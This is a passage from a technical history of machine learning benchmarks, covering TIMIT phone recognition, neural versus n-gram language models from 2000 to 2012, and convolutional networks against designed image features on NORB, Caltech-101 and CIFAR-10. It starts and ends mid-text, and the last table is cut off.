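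The IBM group then added speaker adaptation, which adjusts the system to each speaker's voice. One part estimates the length of the speaker's vocal tract and stretches the frequency scale to match. Another applies a separate transformation to each speaker's measurements. Speaker adaptation and discriminative training together gave an error rate of 20.0%, lower than the 2010 network's. IBM's *Exemplar based sparse representation features from TIMIT to LVCSR* (2011) reports 19.4% with a newer version and 18.6% after adding features based on similar training examples.

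Deep networks overtook the best engineered system without speaker adaptation in 2009 or 2010, but they did not overtake the best system with it until after 2011. Speaker adaptation is a legitimate technique, but it uses information about the speaker that the networks did not have.

Speech groups were already using adaptation and discriminative training on large tasks before IBM applied them to TIMIT, where they lowered the best error rate for an engineered system from 24.4% to 20.0%. This drop was larger than the deep belief network's gain, even after the correction for silences.

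Sainath and colleagues also warn that gains on TIMIT often disappear in a complete system. In their tests, one set of input coefficients beat another by 0.7 points before speaker adaptation but only matched it afterward. The 2009 paper did not test whether its network would keep its advantage after adaptation. Large gains on recorded telephone conversations in 2011 were stronger evidence that deep networks were useful outside TIMIT.

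### Two rates of progress

Neural networks' phone error rates on the core set continued to fall. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton reported 17.7% in 2013 with several stacked LSTM layers, and Tóth reported 16.7% in 2014 with a convolutional network.

| Year | Best neural network results | Best engineered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | | 26.6% |
| 1994 | 26.1% | |
| 1998 | | 24.4% |
| 2008 | 24.6% | |
| 2009 | 23.0%, or about 21.8% with silences | 22.7%, or 20.0% with speaker adaptation |
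| 2010 | 20.5% | |
| 2011 | | 18.6%, with large-vocabulary techniques |
| 2013 | 17.7% | |
| 2014 | 16.7% | |

From 1994 to 2008, the error rate of the best neural network fell by about 0.4% a year. From 2008 to 2014 it fell by about 6% a year, about 15 times as fast. If phones are independent, the later fall of 7.9 points is more than ten times the standard error of a difference between two scores, so chance cannot explain it. The improvement in 2009 was one of several of similar size, so on this benchmark the change in the rate of progress matters more than any single improvement. Still, the 2009 improvement alone equals well over a decade of progress at the earlier rate.

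Neural networks had also improved at about the later pace in the early 1990s. On the complete test set, their error rate fell from 30.2% in 1990 to 25.0% in 1994, a relative drop of almost 5% a year. The long pause in the middle of the period is more unusual. The older networks may have reached their limit, or few people may have been working on the approach that would have improved them. The LSTM design existed from 1997, but the error rate of 24.6% did not appear until 2008. The networks of 2009, by contrast, would have been very slow to train without a graphics card.

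### The Brno networks

An exception came in 2006, in the middle of the pause, when Schwarz and colleagues at Brno University of Technology reported an error rate of 21.48% with neural networks, lower than the deep belief network's rate three years later.

Their design used separate networks to process different stretches of time around the current frame, and a further network to combine their outputs. In effect this was a deep network whose parts were laid out by hand and trained separately. One starting point used two stretches, the sound before and the sound after. Using five stretches, more hidden units and a language model reduced the error rate from 24.84% to 21.48%. In 2007 a related system, which used detectors for features such as "nasal" or "fricative" to revise its answers, reached 20.96%.

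The Brno result is hard to place on the curve, partly because it comes from the complete test set, which seems to be easier than the core set. Robinson's network did 1.1 points worse on the core set, and a system from 2008 did 0.75 points worse there than on a larger selection. In the online discussion *best results on TIMIT* (2010), a researcher named Chen also found the core set harder. Adding one point to the Brno error rate to adjust for this gives about 22.5%.

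The Brno group also used its own set of 39 phones, which merged the closure before a sound like b with the sound itself instead of counting the closure as silence. Lopes and Perdigão report that some researchers expect the Brno system to do worse with the standard phones, but they give no estimate of the difference.

If the phone set made no difference, the error rate of neural networks fell by about 1.2% a year from 1994 to 2006 and by just under 4% a year from 2006 to 2014. Progress would then have sped up by a factor of three instead of 15. If the unusual phones made a two-point difference, the Brno system would be level with the LSTM network of 2008, and most of the flat stretch would remain. The standard core-set curve probably exaggerates the pause, because it omits one of the strongest groups of the period.

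In the same discussion with Chen, Schwarz wrote that methods based on Gaussian mixtures could probably achieve results similar to those of neural networks, but were harder to design.

### The 80% forecast

Lopes and Perdigão plotted two decades of results in their 2011 survey. Accuracy had risen by about 13 percentage points since 1989, mainly in the first five years. The best result they knew of on the core test set was 79.3%, from a deep belief network. They concluded that "an upper bound of about 80% for accuracy will be hard to beat".

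Lopes and Perdigão also pointed out that other researchers had questioned some of the hand-made labels, and that about a fifth of the phone boundaries in TIMIT are less than 40 milliseconds apart, so a system may have fewer than four frames in which to detect a phone. They suspected that systems might already be using all the information in the sound itself, and thought a breakthrough might require knowledge of grammar or meaning.

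The forecast was out of date almost immediately. IBM's system had already reached 80.0% in 2009, and its successor reached 81.4% in the year of the survey. Neural networks then reached 82.3% in 2013 and 83.3% in 2014. Much of this progress came from better models of sound, which had seemed to have no room left for improvement. The survey had put all methods on one slowly rising curve, with the deep belief networks as only the last two points.

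There may still be a limit not far above these figures. Sainath and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which people identified phones from pictures of the sound spectrum with an error rate of about 15%. But they could use their knowledge of words, which the IBM system could not, so the comparison does not establish a limit for machines.

Published scores can also understate what a method can achieve. Michálek and Vaněk, in *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (2018), found that many papers on newer designs reported higher error rates than a simple feedforward deep network could achieve. They also reported that careful training produced a lower error rate than any they knew of in print. If published scores also understated what the networks of 1994 to 2008 could achieve, part of their apparent standstill was due to how people trained them.

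## Neural language models, 2000 to 2012

A speech recogniser often has to choose between word sequences that sound alike. A language model helps by giving the probability of each word after the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_K) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_K | w₁, …, w_K₋₁).

For decades the standard language models were tables of word counts. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) attributes their dominance to their simplicity and excellent performance. Neural networks competed with these models from 2000, mostly on small collections of text.

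### Perplexity

Researchers usually score a language model by its perplexity on a test text, which is its average uncertainty about the next word:

perplexity = [1/P(w₁) · 1/P(w₂ | w₁) · … · 1/P(w_K | w₁, …, w_K₋₁)]^(1/K).

A model that always divides its probability equally among 100 words has a perplexity of 100. Suppose instead that a model gives the three words of a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64. The product of the inverses is 512, and the perplexity is the cube root of this, 8. If the last word had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, so one badly predicted word can double the perplexity of a short text. The logarithm of the perplexity to base 2 is the average number of bits per word, which is 3 in the first three-word example and 2 in the second.

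Percentage reductions in perplexity can be misleading. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues point out in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (2011) that a 20% reduction always saves about 0.32 bits per word, which is 4.8% of the total if the perplexity was 100 but only 3.6% if it was 500. Perplexity also depends on the text and the vocabulary, and the common practice of replacing all rare words with a single symbol makes the test easier.

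### Counting word sequences

An n-gram model predicts each word from only the previous n − 1 words. A trigram model, with n = 3, estimates the probability of a word after two others from how often it followed them in the training text. Most possible triples never occur there. If the model gave them a probability of zero, one such triple in the test text would make the perplexity infinite. Smoothing therefore moves some probability from sequences that occur in the training text to those that don't.

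The strongest n-gram models of the period used versions of Kneser-Ney smoothing, published in 1995. For a word w after a single word v, the formula is

P(w | v) = max(count(v w) − D, 0)/count(v) + [D · N(v)/count(v)] · Q(w).

D is a discount between 0 and 1, and N(v) is the number of different words that followed v. Q(w) is the share of all distinct word pairs in the training text that end in w. Suppose "drank" occurs ten times, followed by "tea" five times, "water" three times and "coffee" twice. Subtracting D = 0.75 from each of these three counts frees 3 × 0.75/10 = 0.225 of the probability. "Milk" never followed "drank", but if it ends 8 of 1,000 distinct pairs, its probability is 0.225 × 0.008 = 0.0018. "Angeles" may be more frequent than "milk", but it follows only "Los", so it ends one pair and its probability after "drank" is about 0.0002. For longer sequences, the same calculation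 replaces Q with the model for sequences one word shorter.

Even with good smoothing, an n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols, so sentences about cats provide no information about dogs. Longer contexts do not solve this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, and nearly all of them are missing from any training text.

### The network of 2000 and 2003

In 2000, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, proposed a network that learns which words are similar while it learns to predict. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) developed the work into a journal paper with the same title. The network predicts a word as follows:

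1. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector of 30 to 100 numbers, stored in a table C. The program looks up the vectors of the n − 1 preceding words and joins them into one long list x.
2. A hidden layer computes a = tanh(d + Hx), where H holds weights and d biases.
3. The output layer computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, y = b + Wx + Ua. The term Wx is an optional direct connection from the word vectors to the scores.
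4. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: P(w) = exp(y_w)/Σᵢ exp(yᵢ).

Backpropagation adjusts the word vectors together with the other weights. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to acquire similar vectors, which lead to similar predictions. In Bengio and colleagues' example, training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also raises the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room.

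In an experiment from 2000, a neural network clearly beat a smoothed trigram model only when it learned its word vectors during training. On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words from varied English texts, the trigram model had a perplexity of 348. A network with fixed word vectors, computed beforehand from word counts, had a perplexity of 345.8. When training could change the vectors, the perplexity fell to 265.

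### Results on the Brown and AP News corpora

The trigram was a weak baseline, so the 2003 paper also compared against Kneser-Ney models and models that group words into classes. The table gives test perplexities on the Brown corpus, with 800,000 training words and a vocabulary of 16,383.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Smoothed trigram | 336 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 321 |
| Best n-gram model, with 500 word classes | 312 |
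| Network alone | 276 |
| The same network averaged with the smoothed trigram | 252 |

The paper's main reported gain, 24%, is the amount by which a perplexity of 312 exceeds one of 252. The mixture lowered perplexity by 19%, and the network alone lowered it by 12%. The network also made better use of context. Increasing the context from two preceding words to four lowered one version's perplexity from 293 to 279, while the Kneser-Ney model's fell only from 323 to 321.

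The second corpus was 14 million words of Associated Press (AP) news. The best n-gram model, a Kneser-Ney 5-gram, had a perplexity of 117, and a neural network mixed with a trigram had 109, or 7% less. The paper gives no score for the network alone, so it is unclear whether it would have beaten the 5-gram by itself. The network had only 60 hidden units and was trained for just five passes through the data. Bengio and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, so a larger network or longer training might well have done better. The smaller gain on this corpus is therefore weak evidence that neural networks lost their advantage as data grew.

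### The cost of the output layer

Those five passes took about three weeks on 40 processors. An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word without computing the others, but the network must compute a score for every word in the vocabulary, even when only one probability is needed, because the softmax adds up the exponentials of all the scores.

The AP News network computed a score for each of the 17,964 words in its vocabulary. Each score combined 561 terms, from five vectors of 100 numbers, 60 hidden units and a bias. The output layer therefore took about 17,964 × 561 = 10.1 million operations per training word, or 99.7% of the computation, while the rest of the network took only about 31,000. This amount of computation kept vocabularies, hidden layers and training texts small.

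Researchers tried several ways around this. The 2000 paper describes a short list, in which the network scores only the words that a trigram model considers likely and the trigram model scores the rest. Importance sampling speeds up training. After each example, ordinary training raises the score of the correct word and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities. Importance sampling estimates the second adjustment from a few words drawn from a faster model. Bengio and colleagues report that it made training a related network 100 times faster, but the 2012 paper warns that the estimates can make learning unstable unless researchers control them carefully.

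Arranging the vocabulary as the leaves of a balanced binary tree shortens the calculation. A vocabulary of 17,964 words then needs at most 15 left-or-right decisions per word instead of 17,964 scores. Mnih and Hinton (2008), in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, note that an earlier tree model by Morin and Bengio was about a hundred times faster than the ordinary network but considerably less accurate, although its tree was based on expert knowledge. Mnih and Hinton built their tree from data. In a simpler, two-level variant, the network predicts the class of the next word and then the word within that class, so 10,000 words in 100 equal classes require 200 scores.

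### Speech recognition and word vectors

Schwenk and Gauvain tested neural language models in complete speech recognisers. In *Using continuous space language models for conversational speech recognition* (2003), the recogniser produced a compact set of likely transcripts, which the neural model then rescored. This lowered the word error rate by more than 0.4 percentage points compared with a carefully tuned n-gram model. Their *Neural network language models for conversational speech recognition* (2004) reported significant reductions in word error rate with training texts of 7 million to more than 21 million words.

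These gains were consistent but small. The neural model was one late component of a system that people would still have described as a hidden Markov model with n-grams, so a history of the best speech recognisers could easily leave it out.

Mnih and Hinton simplified the network in their 2007 log-bilinear model by removing the nonlinear hidden layer. The model multiplies each preceding word's vector by a matrix for its position and adds up the results to predict the next word's vector. It scores each candidate word by taking the dot product of that word's vector and the predicted one, then adding a bias.

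Collobert and Weston (2008) trained a network to give a stretch of real text a higher score than the same stretch with its middle word replaced at random. This avoids the softmax, but the model does not produce probabilities, so it has no perplexity and cannot be plotted on a curve of language-model scores. The work was valuable for its word vectors, which they used for tasks such as semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom). By 2012 other groups had used vectors from language models to recognise names, judge sentiment and parse sentences.

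### Recurrent language models

The 2003 network sees only a fixed number of words. *Recurrent neural network based language model*, by Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), replaced this window with a hidden state s that the network updates at every word:

s(t) = σ(Uw(t) + Ws(t − 1)), P(next word) = softmax(Vs(t)).

Here w(t) is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the current word, and U, W and V are the weight matrices. The network has the same kind of loop as Robinson's phone recogniser of 1990, but by then it was practical to train such a network on several million words.

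The 2011 paper followed the gain on newspaper text as the training data grew.

| Training words | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | Mixed with recurrent network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223,000 | 415 | 333 | 20% |
| 675,000 | 390 | 298 | 24% |
| 2.2 million | 331 | 251 | 24% |
| 6.4 million | 283 | 200 | 29% |
| 37 million | 212 | 133 | 37% |

An influential 2001 study by Goodman had found that the gains from many advanced language models disappeared with more data, so the recurrent network's gain with 37 million words was unexpected. Adding the network cut the word error rate from 12.2% to 10.2%. If this pattern was general, neural language models were capable of more than results on small corpora suggested.

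Mikolov and colleagues also tested recurrent networks on recorded meetings, using a strong recogniser whose n-gram model was trained on more than 1.3 billion words. The word error rate with this model was 24.1%. A recurrent network trained on 5.4 million words of suitable speech transcripts gave 24.2%, and an n-gram model trained on the same transcripts gave 25.7%. Mixing three recurrent networks with the large n-gram model reduced the error rate to 22.8%.

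### Alone and in a mixture

The clearest comparison comes from the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Many groups used the same 930,000 training words, 82,000 test words and 10,000-word vocabulary. For the 2011 paper, Mikolov and colleagues collected results from several groups and scored each model both alone and mixed with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram.

| Model | Design published | Alone | Mixed with 5-gram |
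|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1995 | 141.2 | |
| Feedforward network, close to the 2003 design | 2003 | 141.8 | 114.8 |
| Network with grammatical features | 2004 | 131.3 | 110.0 |
| Log-bilinear model | 2007 | 144.5 | 115.2 |
| Recurrent network | 2010 | 124.7 | 105.7 |
| Committee of recurrent networks | 2011 | 102.1 | 95.5 |
| Committee that keeps learning during the test | 2011 | 101.0 | 92.9 |

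The feedforward network alone was no better than the 5-gram and took far more computation, but mixing the two lowered the perplexity by 19%.

A mixture averages the two models' probabilities for each word, usually with weights. Suppose an n-gram model gives two test words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.001, because it has seen the first sequence often and the second never. A network gives both words 0.02. Each model has a perplexity of 50, but an equal average gives the words 0.21 and 0.0105, for a perplexity of about 21. Perplexity penalises very low probabilities heavily, and an equal average is never less than half the better model's probability. Mixing two models therefore helps if they fail in different places, as with the film ratings in the Netflix Prize.

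Mixing in any sufficiently different model would have given some of this benefit. On the same test, a class-based n-gram model had a perplexity of 170.1 alone, much worse than the 5-gram, but mixing the two gave 126.3, 11% lower than the 5-gram alone. This suggests that the 2003 paper's comparison on Brown, which set a mixture against single n-gram models, somewhat favored the network. But adding neural models to the 5-gram reduced perplexity considerably more than adding the class-based model did.

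The best engineered model in the comparison had a perplexity of 116.6. It combined word classes, word pairs with gaps and a cache, which raises the probability of recently used words. A single recurrent network did not beat this model on its own, and was only slightly ahead when each was mixed with the 5-gram, at 105.7 against 110.0. The date at which neural networks overtook engineered models on this benchmark therefore depends on whether committees and mixtures count.

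This helps explain how neural networks could be useful for a decade without replacing n-grams. In 2005 there was little reason to choose a neural network as a single model, because it was slow and performed about as well as a table of counts. Adding the network to the table could improve results a good deal, but the combination still looked like an improved n-gram system. By 2011, however, recurrent networks had 63% of the weight in a combination of all the available models, while the 5-gram with a cache had 8%. The combination had a perplexity of 83.5. Mikolov and colleagues tuned these weights on the test text itself, though they expected weights from other text to be almost the same.

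### The 2003 design with modern training

In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) tested whether the early networks were limited by their design or by their size and training. They rebuilt the 2003 network for WikiText-103, a benchmark of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and compared it with a Transformer. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, can draw on any earlier word in its input.

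| Model | Weights (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 network at about its original size | 32 | 216.0 |
| 2003 network, enlarged | 221 | 128.2 |
| Modernised, one layer | 123 | 52.8 |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 | 31.7 |
| The same without a summary of distant words | 146 | 41.9 |
| Transformer | 148 | 25.0 |

Measured in bits per word, the modernised network closed 89% of the gap between the 2003 network and the Transformer. Without a new component that summarises words outside the window, the network was closer to the original idea and still closed 76% of the gap. When the input was shorter than 20 words, the network beat a Transformer of the same size.

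Enlarging the old network without changing its training closed only 24% of the gap, so faster computers alone would not have produced these results in 2003. The 16-layer network also needed residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, letting the error signal bypass the layer. Without them, its perplexity was 660, worse than the original network's. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a 2015 method that adjusts the step size for each weight, its perplexity was 418.5. These tests removed one component at a time from a network built to use them all, so they may exaggerate each component's importance. Even so, they make it unlikely that the 2003 network lacked only faster hardware. Its central idea, predicting words from learned vectors, was sound, but much of its potential depended on training methods that did not yet exist.

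Better training also did not remove the design's difficulty with using wider context. On passages where predicting the last word requires that context, the modernised network was right 0.4% of the time and the Transformer 30.6%. Researchers could have missed this difference on a small benchmark. On WikiText-2, which has about 2 million words, the network's test perplexity was 114.3 and the Transformer's was 111.1, although Sun and Iyyer did not fully tune the models for such a small dataset.

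### Steady progress on scattered corpora

On the Penn Treebank, the scores for mixed models suggest gradual progress. The largest step, a drop in perplexity from 141.2 to 114.8, came from adding the earliest neural design. Grammatical features then lowered perplexity to 110.0, and the recurrent network lowered it to 105.7. The fall to 92.9 in 2011 was faster, but it came from averaging many networks and continuing to train them during the test. The scores for networks alone look more like a late jump. The best score fell only from 141.8 to 124.7 between the designs of 2003 and 2010, then to 101.0 a year later.

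Both curves are reconstructions. The feedforward score comes from a later program that closely follows the 2003 design, and the original program might have done worse. Readers at the time could not have drawn either curve from the published papers, because the results were on Brown, Canadian parliamentary records, AP News, telephone conversations and newspaper text, and perplexities on such different corpora cannot be compared. In the 2000 paper, the best unmixed networks had perplexities of 265 on Brown and 46.7 on the parliamentary records. Baselines also changed between papers by the same group. In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues reported a perplexity of 221 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram trained on 6.4 million words of newspaper text. In 2011, they reported 283 for one trained on the same amount.

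Researchers' assessments of neural language models also gradually became more favorable. In 2008 Mnih and Hinton called the models competitive with n-grams and "occasionally superior". In 2012 *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* stated that they routinely outperformed n-grams.

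## NORB, Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10: convolutional networks against designed image features

Between 2004 and 2012, researchers tested neural networks and hand-designed image features for object recognition on three small datasets: NORB (photographs of toys), Caltech-101 (pictures from the web) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs). Which approach did better varied by dataset, partly because the datasets had different numbers of labelled images.

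| Dataset | Categories | Training images | Training images per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORB, plain version | 5 | 24,300 | 4,860 |
| NORB, cluttered version | 6 | 291,600 | 48,600 |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | about 3,000 | at most 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

### Gradient histograms, pyramids and kernels

The best-known designed feature was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It describes a small patch of an image as follows:

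1. At each pixel of a 16-by-16 patch, a program measures how fast the brightness changes horizontally (gₓ) and vertically (gᵧ). The strength of this gradient is √(gₓ² + gᵧ²). With gₓ = 3 and gᵧ = 4, the strength is 5 and the direction is about 53 degrees.
2. The program divides the patch into 16 square cells. In each cell it sorts the gradients into eight directions and adds up the strengths in each direction.
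3. It joins the 16 histograms into one list of 16 × 8 = 128 numbers and scales the list to a length of 1.

Brightening the whole patch by a constant amount does not change the gradients, and the scaling in the last step cancels changes in contrast. If an edge moves by a pixel, it usually stays in the same cell. So the designer has built in some knowledge that a neural network would have to learn from examples.

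Researchers sorted SIFT lists from many images into a few hundred groups, called visual words, and described each image by how often each word occurred in it. These counts don't record where in the image the words occur. Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce addressed this in 2006 with the spatial pyramid, which counts the words separately in the whole image, in each quarter and in each sixteenth. With 200 visual words, these 21 regions give 21 × 200 = 4,200 counts.

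A support vector machine then compared images using a kernel that takes the smaller of the two images' counts for each word in each cell and adds these up, giving more weight to matches in small cells. Suppose a word occurs four times in each of two images. In the first, all four are in the top left quarter. In the second, one is there and three are in the bottom right. The images share four occurrences overall but only one when compared quarter by quarter. A pyramid with just these two levels weights them equally, so the similarity is 2.5, compared with 4 for two identical images. On Caltech-101, the full pyramid raised accuracy from 41.2% to 64.6%.

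Later systems combined several kernels, such as those for shape, colour and texture, into a weighted sum K = Σₘ βₘKₘ and learned the weights βₘ from the training images.

### Toys on plain and cluttered backgrounds

LeCun, Huang and Bottou built NORB so that objects could be identified only by shape (*Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, 2004). They took 50 toys from five categories (four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars) and painted them the same green. They photographed each toy on a turntable with two side-by-side cameras, from many angles and under six kinds of lighting, and converted the images to greyscale. Five toys per category went into the training set and the other five into the test set, so a system had to recognise toys it had never seen.

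In the plain version of NORB, each toy stands in the centre of a uniform background. For the cluttered version, a program slightly moved, turned and rescaled the toys, pasted them onto busy backgrounds and put part of another toy near the edge. This version also has a sixth category for backgrounds with no toy in the centre.

| Method | Plain | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on pixels, 2004 | 18.4% | |
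| Support vector machine on pixels, 2004 | 12.6% | too large to train |
| Support vector machine on pixels, 2006 | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network, 2004 | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Convolutional network, 2006 | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Convolutional network with a support vector machine as last layer, 2006 | | 5.9% |
| Convolutional network, 2010 | | 5.60% |
| Single layer of features, 2011 | | 5.00% |
| Committee of four convolutional networks, 2012 | | 2.70% |

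The support vector machine was at a disadvantage on the plain version in 2004 because LeCun and his co-authors trained it on shrunken images from one camera, after training on the full stereo images had not finished in several days. By the time of LeCun's talk *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, the source of the 2006 figures, a parallel program could train the machine on full images. The network still made half as many errors as the support vector machine.

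NORB's 24,300 plain test images show only 25 toys, so each toy accounts for 4% of the test. The six-point gap in 2004 corresponds to all the images of one and a half toys, so a different choice of toys could have changed it considerably.

The gap is much larger on the cluttered version. LeCun's explanation is that a support vector machine working on pixels compares each new image with stored training images, which serve as templates. The plain version has 972 views of each toy. If a toy can also shift by up to three pixels in any direction, each view has 49 possible positions, which makes 47,628 templates per toy before counting changes in size and background. The 2004 results fit this explanation. When the test toys were moved and rescaled slightly, support vector machines trained on the plain images had error rates of 34% and 48%. A convolutional network had an error rate of 7.1%, but it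 had been trained on images altered in this way, and there were too many of these to train the support vector machines on.

In 2006, a support vector machine had an error rate of 43.3% on raw pixels but only 5.9% in a hybrid system that gave it features from a convolutional network. Its high error rate on pixels was therefore due to the input rather than the way it drew boundaries between classes.

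But none of these support vector machines used SIFT or anything like it. They worked on pixels or on principal components, which are weighted sums of pixels chosen to preserve as much variation as possible. The NORB results are therefore good evidence that learned local features beat raw pixels, but they provide little evidence about how learned features compared with the designed features that most vision researchers used.

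Convolutional networks also did not keep their lead. Coates and Ng achieved the 5.00% error of 2011 with a single layer of features and a linear classifier. Cireşan and colleagues regained the record in 2012 with a committee of convolutional networks. Noting that earlier groups had not used all the training images, they first trained on only a fifth of them. Their single networks then averaged 4.72%, slightly better than Coates and Ng, and the committee reached 3.57%. With all the images, the single networks averaged 3.40% and the committee reached 2.70%. The fall from 5.00% to 2.70% reflects a small gain from a better single network and larger gains from combining networks and from more data.

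### Thirty pictures per category

Caltech-101 has 9,144 pictures of objects such as anchors, beavers and metronomes. Researchers usually train on 15 or 30 randomly chosen pictures per category, test on up to 50 others, and average the accuracy over the categories.

Convolutional networks did badly on Caltech-101 at first. In his talk *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) reported that a network trained only on labelled images reached 20% accuracy. He was the best-known advocate of learning features, but he described fixed features followed by a kernel classifier as the only architecture that could work with 30 examples per category. His lecture slides *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2009) again used Caltech-101 as the example of a task with too few labelled images for supervised convolutional networks.

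Unsupervised learning helped Ranzato, Huang and colleagues reach 54% accuracy on Caltech-101 in their 2007 paper *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*. Their method runs several filters over an image patch and keeps each filter's strongest response and its position. A decoder rebuilds the patch from these responses and positions, and training adjusts the filters to make the reconstruction accurate while only a few responses are active at once. Once the filters are trained, the method discards the positions, so the remaining features represent what is in the patch regardless of small shifts. It then trains a second layer in the same way on the output of the first, and only the classifier on top needs labels. The paper attributes the failure of purely supervised networks on small datasets to overfitting.

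In a 2008 talk, LeCun presented a test that varied the operations between the same 96 learned filters and a linear classifier.

| Operation applied to the filter responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| S-shaped function | 16% |
| Absolute value | 51% |
| Absolute value, with local normalisation before the filters | 56% |
| Absolute value, with local normalisation before and after | 58% |

The absolute value matters so much because pooling averages nearby responses. A filter that responds with +2 to a change from dark to light responds with −2 to a change from light to dark. If both occur close together, as they do on either side of a thin line, averaging gives 0 and the line disappears, whereas averaging the absolute values gives 2. Local normalisation adjusts each response for the average and spread of the responses around it, so that faint parts of a picture count as much as strong ones.

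### Random filters

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun tested these operations more systematically in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009). Their best design had two stages, each with filters, absolute values, local normalisation and pooling. With 30 training pictures per category, they compared four ways of setting its filters:

| Filters | Accuracy on Caltech-101 |
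|---|---|
| Random, never trained | 62.9% |
| Learned without labels | 63.7% |
| Random at first, then trained with labels | 64.7% |
| Learned without labels, then trained with labels | 65.5% |

Random filters did nearly as well as any others, and about as well as Lazebnik and colleagues' spatial pyramid. A random filter still responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, and rectifying and pooling its responses makes them insensitive to small shifts. Most of the useful structure is in those operations, which people designed, so the system with random filters is hardly a learned method.

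The third row matters more for the history of neural networks. Design changes raised the accuracy of an ordinary supervised convolutional network from 20% to 64.7% on the same kind of training set. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), written in 2011 but never published in a journal or at a conference, cites then-recent results suggesting that unsupervised pretraining adds little once a network has the right nonlinear functions. This agrees with Glorot and others' findings on digits at about the same time.

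The 2009 group also varied the number of labelled images on NORB. Random filters did surprisingly well with very few labels, but learned filters were clearly better with many. Results on Caltech-101 could hardly show the benefit of learning features, because the dataset had too few examples to learn them from.

Within three years of the spatial pyramid, the best reported accuracy of systems using designed features had reached 84.3%, almost 19 points above the best convolutional system in the table.

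### A single layer of features on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 gave networks many more examples per category. Alex Krizhevsky, who later trained networks on ImageNet, described CIFAR-10 in a 2009 report from the University of Toronto. The dataset has 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as frogs, ships and trucks. The pictures vary greatly within a category, and some show only part of the object.

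| Year | System | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Krizhevsky, one hidden layer, pretrained as an RBM | 35.2% |
| 2010 | Krizhevsky, convolutional deep belief network | 21.1% |
| 2011 | Coates, Ng and Lee, single layer of k-means features | 20.4% |
| 2011 | Cireşan and colleagues, convolutional network | 19.51% |
| 2011 | Coates and Ng, single layer with a different encoding | 18.50% |
| 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues, single convolutional networks | 15.6% to 20.3% |
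| 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues, committee of eight | 11.21% |

The k-means system was an awkward result for anyone who believed in depth. It works like this:

1. Cut many small patches at random from the training images, adjust their brightness and contrast, and remove the correlations between neighbouring pixels.
2. Sort the patches into K groups with k-means, which assigns every patch to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
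3. For every patch of a new image, measure its distance zₖ to each centre. Feature k is max(0, z̄ − zₖ), where z̄ is the average of the distances. If the distances to three centres are 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4 and the features are 2, 1 and 0.
4. Add up the features in each quarter of the image and give the 4K totals to a linear support vector machine.

Coates, Ng and Lee found that the number of features and the spacing of the patches mattered more than the method used to learn the features. With K = 4,000, their system, which learned its features with a clustering algorithm from the 1950s, scored 0.7 points higher than Krizhevsky's convolutional deep belief network, which needed several trained layers. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the two systems performed about equally well.

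K-means learns its features from the data, so they are not designed by hand like Lowe's SIFT. K-means is also not a neural network, so the system belongs only on the record curve.

Neural networks regained the lead on CIFAR-10 in 2012. Cireşan and colleagues trained eight networks with an average error rate of 17.42%, and averaging their predictions cut this by over a third, to 11.21%. The four networks trained on the original photographs all beat the 18.50% of Coates and Ng's single-layer system, with an average of 15.91%. Three of the four trained on photographs with adjusted contrast did worse than 18.50%. Most of the improvement from 18.50% to 11.21% came from combining the networks.

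The convolutional networks had also overtaken competing systems with the help of altered copies of the training images. Without these copies, one network had an error rate of 28%, far worse than that of the k-means system. Shifting the training images by up to 5% lowered it to 20%. Larger shifts, together with small rotations and changes in size, lowered it by another three percentage points. Even 5,000 labelled images per category were too few for these networks without copies altered in ways that people knew did not affect the category.

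### The same network with and without ImageNet

After the 2012 contest, researchers could test how far a shortage of labels had held networks back. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used an eight-layer network much like the contest winner. They trained one copy on Caltech-101 alone, starting from random weights. They trained another on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, froze its first seven layers, and trained only a new output layer on Caltech-101. They found 44 pictures that appeared in both datasets and removed them from the ImageNet training set to keep the test fair.

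| System | 15 pictures per category | 30 pictures per category |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Caltech-101 alone | 22.8% | 46.5% |
| Sparse-coding system, 2013 | | 81.4% |
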